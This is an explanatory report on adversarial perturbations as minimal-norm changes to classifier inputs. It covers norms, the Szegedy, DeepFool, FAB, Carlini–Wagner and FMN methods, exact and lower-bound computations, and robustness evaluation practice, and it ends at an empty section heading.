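# Adversarial perturbations as smallest changes: the minimal-norm definition and its limits for text and other discrete inputs

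## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does "smallest" mean?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to alter the model's output even though the correct output stays the same. In the standard example, someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labels it an ostrich. Researchers usually require the change to be the smallest that has this effect, or at least to stay below a fixed limit. They measure its size with a norm, which is a measure of a vector's length. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples (the altered inputs) as samples whose classification an attacker can change, "often with only minimal perturbation". The size condition developed in work on images. It is harder to apply to text, because a sentence consists of separate symbols and has to remain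 readable.

The idea is older than the research on images. NIST traces early instances to 1988 and, from 2004 on, to work on spam filters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalized it by defining a filter's minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message the filter lets through, where a message's cost is the sum of its weighted differences from the one the spammer would most like to send. If the features record only which words a message contains, and every weight is one, the cost is the number of words added or removed. The smallest-change idea was therefore applied to text eight years before the paper on images that made it famous, although these features ignore word order and don't show whether the result still reads as a sentence.

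### Classifiers, images and norms

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network classifier first computes one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) represent a grey image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw intensities, each between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector three times as long. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, becomes a vector of 784 numbers.

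Altering a picture x means adding a second vector r, the perturbation, and the size of the alteration is the length of r. That length can be measured in several ways. For p of 1 or more, the general formula is ‖r‖ₚ = (Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and nearly all the literature uses one or more of four measures. The table gives the value of each measure for two perturbations of a four-pixel picture.

| Measure | What it computes | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
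|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of non-zero entries | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute entries | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Both vectors have the same Euclidean length. By ℓ0 and ℓ1 the concentrated change is the smaller of the two, and by ℓ∞ the spread-out change is. (ℓ0 is a norm only by convention: doubling a vector doubles its length under a true norm, but leaves the count of non-zero entries as it was.)

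The choice of norm matters more as pictures grow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights have an average magnitude of m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn, because the small changes add up, but the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n is. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the total moves by 0.78 for an MNIST digit and by 120 for a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels.

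### The smallest-change problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the problem from which most later work descends:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here x is an image of m numbers, f is the classifier, and l is a label the researcher picks in advance. The constraint f(x + r) = l means that the classifier must give the altered image that label. The constraint x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m keeps every number between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image. If the classifier already outputs l for x, the solution is trivial because r is zero. Otherwise x + r is the closest image to x that the classifier labels l. If several images are equally close, Szegedy and colleagues take any one of them.

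The problem does not include the correct label of x + r. Szegedy and colleagues rely on r being short to keep the content of the picture the same.

Many later researchers drop the target l and accept any wrong label. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this untargeted form for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima across all wrong labels.

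The smallest change that flips a classifier's label depends on the norm, even for a very simple classifier. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and, from a given starting point, its label flips when 3x₁ + 4x₂ rises by 1. Under ℓ2, the smallest change is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2. Under ℓ∞, it is (0.143, 0.143), which moves both inputs equally. Under ℓ1, it is (0, 0.25), which changes only the input with the larger weight.

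For a neural network no formula gives the answer. A label also flips all at once, so the constraint f(x + r) = l provides no measure of progress towards satisfying it. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss, a continuous quantity that falls as the score for label l rises, and solved

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

by box-constrained L-BFGS. This is a general-purpose method of minimisation that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients and chooses each step accordingly; "box-constrained" means that it keeps every entry between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of size against the price of missing the target. With c near zero the method will accept a long r to make the label certain, and with a very large c it will hardly move the image at all. One solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the shortest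 r that still produces the label l.

Szegedy and colleagues misleadingly describe searching for the minimum c at which the label changes. Because c multiplies the size of r, the largest c that still works gives the shortest successful perturbation. "Minimum" would be correct if c multiplied the loss instead. Carlini and Wagner describe the search correctly, as one for the constant that yields an adversarial example of minimum distance. Szegedy and colleagues note that the procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, that is, bowl-shaped with a single lowest region. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the procedure finds a short r, but possibly not the shortest.

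### What the first experiments found

Szegedy and colleagues applied the method to small classifiers for MNIST digits, to the large photograph classifier AlexNet, and to a car detector built on a network that had learned from about ten million unlabeled YouTube images. For every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

For MNIST, they reported the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and n = 784 is the number of pixels. Multiplying by √784 = 28 converts it to an ℓ2 length.

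| MNIST model | Error on ordinary test images | Average minimum distortion per pixel | As an ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, extreme weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

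Switching two or three pixels from fully off to fully on gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. Spread over the whole digit, that is about 0.06 per pixel. The model that needed the largest change, at 0.14, was also the least accurate, misclassifying one ordinary test image in five, so a long distance to the nearest error does not by itself show that a model is good. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065, and the network labelled every perturbed image in the published sample an ostrich.

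When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the pictures became hardly readable, but the models still labeled 51% correctly. Perturbations about one sixteenth that size, computed for the particular model, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise closer to that smaller size, with a standard deviation of 0.1, left all six models at roughly their usual error on the training images, and the two networks with two hidden layers made no errors.

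The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its length. Goodfellow and colleagues later explained that zero-mean random noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so most of it cancels out before it reaches the output.

The smallest perturbation also depends on the model it was computed for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two identically built networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Minimal perturbations computed for one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% in the other. When the team enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size caused 2.7%. A plausible explanation is that a minimal perturbation stops just past one network's boundary between two labels, and the other network's boundary is slightly further away.

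### Fixing the budget instead

The same question has a second formulation. The researcher sets a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise loss(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

where y is the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for an ℓ∞ budget from the way computers store pictures. With 8 bits per pixel, an image file discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to one. They approximated the maximum in a single step, by moving every pixel ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps and returned to the permitted region after each. They also placed the maximisation inside training, so that the model's parameters minimise the loss on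 the worst permitted version of each image.

In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) present both formulations, calling the fixed-budget one the "max-loss form" and the minimal-norm one the "min-radius form". The fixed-budget form is the usual choice for training and scoring models. The minimal-norm form gives, for each input, the size of the smallest change that alters the model's output. Liang and colleagues call this size the robustness radius, and this report calls it the minimal adversarial distance.

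Both problems, when solved exactly, show whether a change within ε can make the model err. It can if and only if the minimal adversarial distance is at most ε. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every permitted change, so it equals the share whose minimal adversarial distance exceeds ε. Scionis and colleagues use this identity to plot robust accuracy over all budgets from a set of minimal distances, whereas an evaluation at one budget gives a single point on that curve.

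The agreement depends on the loss. Most researchers train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label, but the input that maximises it may still be classified correctly. Suppose perturbations within the budget can produce two sets of scores from a classifier with three labels. In the first set, the correct label scores 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, so the classifier is right with a loss of 1.08. In the second, the correct label scores 0.45 and a wrong one 0.54, so the classifier is wrong with a loss of 0.80. Maximising cross-entropy selects the first set and misses the error. The margin loss that Liang and colleagues describe, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids this because it is positive exactly when the model errs.

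The agreement also depends on solving the problems fully, which numerical methods seldom guarantee. If a search finds a successful change of length 0.5, the minimal distance is at most 0.5 but could be smaller. If a search finds nothing within ε, an adversarial example may still exist there. Overestimating the minimal distance or missing an example within ε makes a model look more robust than it is. Finding the minimal norm is the harder of the two tasks. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, explains that the method must both find an adversarial example and shrink the perturbation.

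Comparing models at a single budget can also mislead. For example, one model might fail on every image at a distance of 1.0, while another fails on half the images at 0.3 and on the rest at 2.0. The first model's robust accuracy is 100% at a budget of 0.5 and 0% at 1.5, while the second's is 50% at both, so their ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget ε away from its usual value, 17 of their 20 models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

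### The model's answer and the correct answer

The definition so far considers only the model's output, but an adversarial example in the full sense must also keep its correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) includes this condition by positing an oracle that returns the correct label of any input. A change to the input is adversarial if it changes the model's answer but not the oracle's. The paper also defines the reverse case, in which the oracle's answer changes but the model's does not. This is also an error, and a test that checks only for changes in the model's output will miss it.

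The oracle yields a second distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the size of the smallest change that moves an input into a different correct class, or, as a formula,

ε*(x) = min { ‖r‖ : O(x + r) is neither y nor "unlabelable" }

where O is the oracle and y the correct label of x. This is the label-changing distance. Their oracle has a class for inputs that nobody could label, such as a digit smeared beyond recognition, and the formula leaves these out. A change can thus be shorter than the label-changing distance and still ruin the picture.

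A one-pixel image shows how the two distances are related. Suppose the correct label is "dark" below an intensity of 0.5 and "light" at 0.5 or above, and the input is 0.2. The label-changing distance is 0.3. A model that switches to "light" at 0.35 has a minimal adversarial distance of 0.15, and every intensity from 0.35 up to 0.5 is a true adversarial example. A model that switches at 0.6 has a minimal adversarial distance of 0.4. It looks more robust, but it is wrong about every intensity from 0.5 up to 0.6. A perfect model switches at 0.5, so its two distances are equal.

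A longer minimal adversarial distance is therefore an improvement only up to the label-changing distance. Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which makes it immune to perturbations of any size but useless. The budget ε must also stay within the label-changing distance. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the usual definition, which requires only a changed output within ε, rests on the unstated assumption that no change within ε alters the correct label. Computing the label-changing distance requires the oracle, which in practice means asking people, so researchers generally fix ε by convention and leave the assumption unchecked.

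### Tokens, and three assumptions

For text, software first cuts the input into tokens, which are characters, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A one-hot vector represents each token, with a 1 in that token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of five words, the third word is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The model then replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training, and uses the embeddings in the rest of the computation. Researchers also use "embedding" for a single vector that represents a whole sentence.

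The smallest-change definition is useful for images because of three assumptions, and each is harder to justify for text, for a different reason.

The minimal-norm definition requires that small changes to an input be possible. If pixel intensities are continuous, a perturbation can be shortened by one per cent and the result is still a picture. Stored images have only 256 intensities, because they use 8 bits, but the steps between them are small enough for the definition to be useful. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

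The definition assumes that a perturbation with a small norm leaves the correct label unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that tiny perturbations typically do not change an image's class. The argument from 8-bit storage supports them for budgets near 1/255, but the budgets in use are often larger. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves allowed 0.25 on MNIST and justified it differently, noting that its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits. Carlini and Wagner treat the common norms as reasonable approximations to human perception but add that no metric matches it perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail even for images, using digits whose true class changes within customary budgets.

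Finally, gradients have to guide the search. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how well this works by starting their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This suggests that a gradient method rarely misses a much better solution that another gradient method would find. They acknowledge that an isolated better solution could still exist, and Liang and colleagues found that the default settings of a standard attack package often stop the search too early. Even so, an image offers a usable direction at every point. For language, NIST lists the main challenges as the discrete domain and the need for an altered text to respect the meaning of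 the original.

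## How is the smallest perturbation computed, and how close do methods get to the true minimum?

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a formula gives the smallest perturbation exactly. For a neural network, a search gives an upper bound on the true minimum, and a proof can give a lower bound. The two bounds have met only on very small networks, where a standard search method came within about 12% of the true minimum on average.

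### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier with two labels computes the score s(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each feature of x times its weight and b is a constant. It outputs one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The inputs that score zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when x has two features and a flat surface, or hyperplane, when it has more.

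A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so the shortest route to the boundary is the shortest r for which w·r = −s(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given length can do: |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are the duals of each other. Some r always reaches the limit, so

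minimal adversarial distance = |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q

With the weights w = (3, 4) from the earlier two-input example, b = −6 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, and the formula gives the same three distances as that example.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| ℓ1 | largest weight = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

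At these distances the score is zero, and the slightest further step flips the label. With more than two labels, the minimum is the smallest of the distances to the wrong labels. For each wrong label, the score is the difference between the correct label's logit and the wrong label's, and the weights are the difference between the two labels' weights.

This formula can fail because pixels have a limited range. At x = (1, 0.2), the same classifier gives a score of −2.2, and the formula gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.44, reached at the point (1.264, 0.552). But the first input cannot exceed 1, and clipping it back to 1 leaves a score of −0.79, so the label does not change. The smallest change within the allowed range raises only the second input, by 0.55. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, showed how to solve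 the range-limited problem exactly in little more time than it takes to sort the pixels. For ℓ1, their algorithm pushes the pixel with the largest weight to the end of its range, then the next, until the score reaches zero.

The formula also shows how tiny changes add up. For n weights with an average magnitude of m, the ℓ∞ distance is |s(x)|/(mn). Suppose a digit of 784 pixels has a score of 1 and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. The ℓ∞ distance is then 0.013 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.36. The ℓ1 distance is 10, equivalent to switching ten pixels fully on or off, and adding more pixels with weights of the same magnitude would not reduce it.

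Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They moved every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction made an error more likely, which raised the error rate to 99%. For a linear model, this single step is the most damaging change possible within the ℓ∞ budget. The same step, computed from the gradient, made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits. They took this as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. Most search methods rely on that approximation.

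### Repeated linear approximation: DeepFool and FAB

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, but close to any one image a flat surface approximates it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into an algorithm. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets out its steps for the ℓ2 norm:

1. For each wrong label, divide the gap between its output and the original label's by the length of the difference between their gradients. This is the linear formula applied at the current image.
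2. Pick the label with the smallest result, and move the image straight to the approximate boundary for that label.
3. If the network still outputs the original label, compute new gradients at the new image and repeat. Otherwise stop.

For a linear classifier with two labels, DeepFool's first step lands on the nearest point of the decision boundary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classifies DeepFool as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation for a neural network.

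DeepFool can miss the minimum even in a simple case. Suppose the score is s(x) = x₂ − x₁², where x₁ and x₂ can be any real numbers, and the starting point is (0, 1), where the score is 1. The gradient there is (0, 1), so the linear approximation places the nearest boundary point straight below, at distance 1. DeepFool moves to (0, 0), which is on the true boundary, and stops. But the true boundary is a parabola, and its nearest point, (0.707, 0.5), is only 0.866 from the start, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 15% longer than the minimum.

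Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, identified two weaknesses in DeepFool. After the first step, nothing draws it back towards the original image, and it ignores the pixel range while moving and clips the result afterwards. Their method, FAB, also approximates the boundary by a hyperplane, but it finds two permitted points on that hyperplane, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original. The next image is a weighted average of these points, pushed slightly past the hyperplane. The point nearest the original gets at most 10% of the weight, because the approximation is reliable only near the current image.

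When FAB finds a misclassified image, it records the distance and moves a tenth of the way back towards the original. From there, it follows the boundary to closer points. It can also restart from random positions near the original. In the parabola example, if FAB started from (0, 1), it would stay on the vertical line, because both of the nearest points it computes lie on that line. If it started slightly to one side, it could move along the curve towards the closer point.

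Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. Average ℓ2 robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In one case, accuracy under DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than under the best attack. These results do not support the claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that DeepFool can "reliably quantify the robustness" of classifiers. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the many-step method of Mądry and colleagues did slightly better than FAB under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

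### A searched penalty: Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of Szegedy and colleagues, who added a penalty for missing the target label to the size of the perturbation, but they changed the penalty. As Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, restate it, the method solves

minimise d(x, x′) + c · max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), 0)

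where d is the distance between the original x and the altered image x′, Zᵢ is the logit for label i, and t is the target label. The penalty is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest other logit. It falls to zero as soon as the target draws level, so the method gains nothing by making the network more confident in the wrong label.

The linear example shows the effect of c. Let d be the squared ℓ2 length, and let t be the distance moved from (1, 1) straight towards the boundary. The score falls from 1 to 1 − 5t, so the quantity to minimise is t² + c · max(1 − 5t, 0). If c is below 0.08, the minimum is at t = 2.5c, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 0.08 or more, the minimum is on the boundary, at t = 0.2. For a network, this threshold differs from image to image, so the method finds c by binary search. Like the method of Szegedy and colleagues, it repeats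 the whole minimisation for each value it tries.

### A budget that adapts: FMN

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this search by changing the budget during a single run. Each round of its method, FMN, first sets the budget ε and then improves the perturbation within it.

- If no attempt has succeeded yet, FMN sets ε to the current length plus the linear formula's estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary.
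- If the current image fools the network, FMN shrinks ε by a small percentage, or to the length of the best perturbation so far if that is shorter.
- If the current image does not fool the network but an earlier one did, FMN enlarges ε by the same small percentage.

At each step, FMN lowers its budget for the perturbation's size by a percentage if the current input is misclassified, and raises it by the same percentage if not. With a percentage of 5, a success at a budget of 2.0 lowers it to 1.9, and a failure at 1.9 raises it to 1.995. FMN then takes one gradient step towards misclassification and pulls the result back inside the budget and the pixel range. The percentage shrinks during the run, so the budget settles near the boundary between success and failure. FMN works for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

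Pintor and colleagues tested it against other methods, tuning each method separately for every image. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance each method found on two MNIST networks, one undefended and one that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Method | Undefended network | Network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 | 4.22 |
| FAB | 1.45 | 1.36 |
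| FMN | 1.41 | 1.23 |

The methods nearly agree on the undefended network, but on the defended one the Carlini–Wagner figure is more than three times FMN's. The Carlini–Wagner figures imply that the training almost tripled the network's resistance to ℓ2 perturbations, whereas FMN's imply that the defended network is slightly easier to fool than the undefended one.

### Why every search gives an upper bound

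Every distance these methods report is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because the search may have missed a closer adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner write that one can evaluate a network either by proving a lower bound or by constructing attacks that demonstrate an upper bound. They add that a weak attack may give an upper bound too high to be useful.

Their example was defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried, so the earlier attacks had missed examples that existed.

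Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the many-step method with the cross-entropy loss, and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2%. They then divided the network's logits by a million. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the network's labels and adversarial examples stay the same, but the measured robust accuracy fell to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. The original logits were so large that the gradient of the loss had rounded to zero, so the search had no direction to follow. FAB avoids this problem by using differences between logits, and under FAB the unaltered network's robust accuracy was 0.3%.

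Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) also show that attacks search imperfectly. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, they kept the total ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single pixel value. The cap only removes options, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without it. Yet against one ImageNet network, a standard attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search missed adversarial examples that were available to it. On another ImageNet network, the capped attack led by 4 percentage points after one run and by 2 with the best of five runs, so additional searching closed part of the gap.

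The same experiments showed that an ℓ1 attack rarely needs the few large changes that the linear formula suggests. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary network and dataset, capping each change at 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the uncapped attack's success rate. The largest single change typically fell by about 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many pixel values. The attack had to work within the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished FMN perturbations to the cap, the success rate on CIFAR-10 images was 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when FMN applied the cap throughout. Results were less consistent for networks trained to resist attacks, and for some of them any cap noticeably reduced the success rate. The 97% is relative to each uncapped attack's success rate, which can be well below the best possible, as the ImageNet case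 shows.

### Exact minima on small networks

Finding the true minimum is possible in principle for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Within a region of inputs where the same units are on, the network is linear and the smallest change is easy to find. The difficulty is the number of regions, since a network with 50 ReLUs has up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, on-off patterns.

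A mixed-integer program represents each unit's state with a 0-or-1 variable and each pixel with a continuous one. A solver can then discard large groups of patterns of unit states at once, and its final answer is exact. But the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Croce and Hein call the computation prohibitive for large, normally trained networks.

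Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used an exact solver, Reluplex, to measure how close the searches come to the true minimum. Given an image and a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance or produces one. Carlini and colleagues started from the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and repeatedly halved the interval in which the minimum could lie, until it was narrower than 0.001. They used ten MNIST digits, each with nine wrong target labels, for 90 searches per row of the table. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and was 97% accurate. They trained a second version to resist attacks, using the method of Mądry and colleagues.

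| Network and norm | Searches the solver finished | Average Carlini–Wagner distance | Average proven minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set the second row aside because so few searches finished, and concluded that the attack comes close to the optimum. But individual results varied widely around the averages, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. For the digit 9, on the adversarially trained network under ℓ∞, the proven minima were 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target label.

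This happened because gradient descent settled in a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. When the team first moved the image slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent found that solution. First moving the image in random directions helped little.

The solver timed out on more than half of the ordinary network's ℓ∞ searches, so the 11.6% figure covers only the searches it finished. The gap is unknown for the rest and for networks thousands of times larger.

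Researchers can also use exact minima to test a defence without relying on any attack. Across the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn that result for this small network and these images. In seven of the 35 searches, however, training reduced the minimum, by 12.8% on average.

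### Lower bounds without an exact solution

A lower bound takes less work than an exact minimum. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one from how fast the network's outputs can change. Suppose the correct label leads a wrong one by some margin, and the margin can shrink by at most L per unit of distance anywhere within a radius R of the image. Then no perturbation shorter than both margin/L and R can close the gap. L is a Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function changes over a region. Written out for every wrong label j, with c as the correct label, the guaranteed distance is

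max over R > 0 of min { minⱼ (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / max_y ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇fⱼ(y)‖_q , R }

where f gives the network's outputs, ∇ denotes a gradient and y ranges over all inputs within R of x. The fraction is the linear formula again, with the weights replaced by the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so the bound is exact.

In the parabola example, the margin at (0, 1) is 1 and the steepest slope within distance R of that point is √(1 + 4R²). Setting R to about 0.625 gives the largest guaranteed distance, which is also about 0.625. The true minimum of 0.866 lies between this proven lower bound and DeepFool's upper bound of 1. A single L for all inputs would give no guarantee here, because the slope increases without limit as x₁ grows.

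Measuring the slope locally also gave better lower bounds on real data. Hein and Andriushchenko tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their local bounds were always larger than those from a global constant, by a factor of up to eight. Each bound is a certificate for the image in question, since it holds against every possible attack. Hein and Andriushchenko could compute the bound only for these shallow networks and for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The amount of computation rises quickly for deeper networks, and they called finding tight lower bounds for them a major open problem.

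### Present practice

For large networks, researchers still depend on attacks, and they combine several to reduce the risk of a failed search. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of the many-step gradient method with different losses, one is FAB, and one is Square, which works without gradients. Each run measures robust accuracy at a single budget.

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses minimum-norm attacks to draw the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, which they call the robustness–perturbation curve. They run a pool of attacks on each image and keep the shortest distance any of them finds. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest robust accuracy the pool can demonstrate at each budget. They score each attack with an index from *AttackBench* that compares the area under the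 attack's curve with the area under the frontier. The table gives an example with two invented attacks on three images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Attack B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| Frontier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0, so the comparison stops there and B's 1.2 counts as 1.0. The area under a curve is then the average distance, which is 0.73 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.63 for the frontier. An attack's index is (1 − its average) / (1 − the frontier's average). Only the two attacks combined match the frontier.

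Because attacks complement each other in this way, Scionis and colleagues built a combination of attacks for each norm, repeatedly adding the attack that gained the most for the computation it required. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The next table shows the number of held-out networks on which the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

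| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The largest combination can use up to 12,000 passes through the network per image, more than AutoAttack needed on any of the 13 networks. But extra computation does not explain the ℓ2 result, because a combination limited to 4,000 passes did as well over the whole curve on 12 of the 13. One of the larger differences under ℓ2 was on an ImageNet network, where robust accuracy was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new combination. Under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its usual budget, by 0.2 percentage points on average.

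Even with better attacks, the ranking of networks still changes with the budget ε, as it did on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ as ε varied. Scionis and colleagues therefore rank networks by the area under the whole curve, so no single ε has to be chosen, but the ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that came first under ℓ∞ fell into the bottom half under each of the other three norms. A network trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranked in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but 16th of 20 under ℓ∞.

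The frontier consists of upper bounds on the true minimum. An attack that scores 99% on the index is close to the best result in the pool, but we don't know how far that result is from the true minimum. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, it does not fairly test defences that hide or distort gradients.

This also affects comparisons between two networks. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because further searching can only lower the new curve. That reasoning is correct for the measured curves, but the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new defence's curve.

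## Does a small norm guarantee that the meaning is unchanged, even for images?

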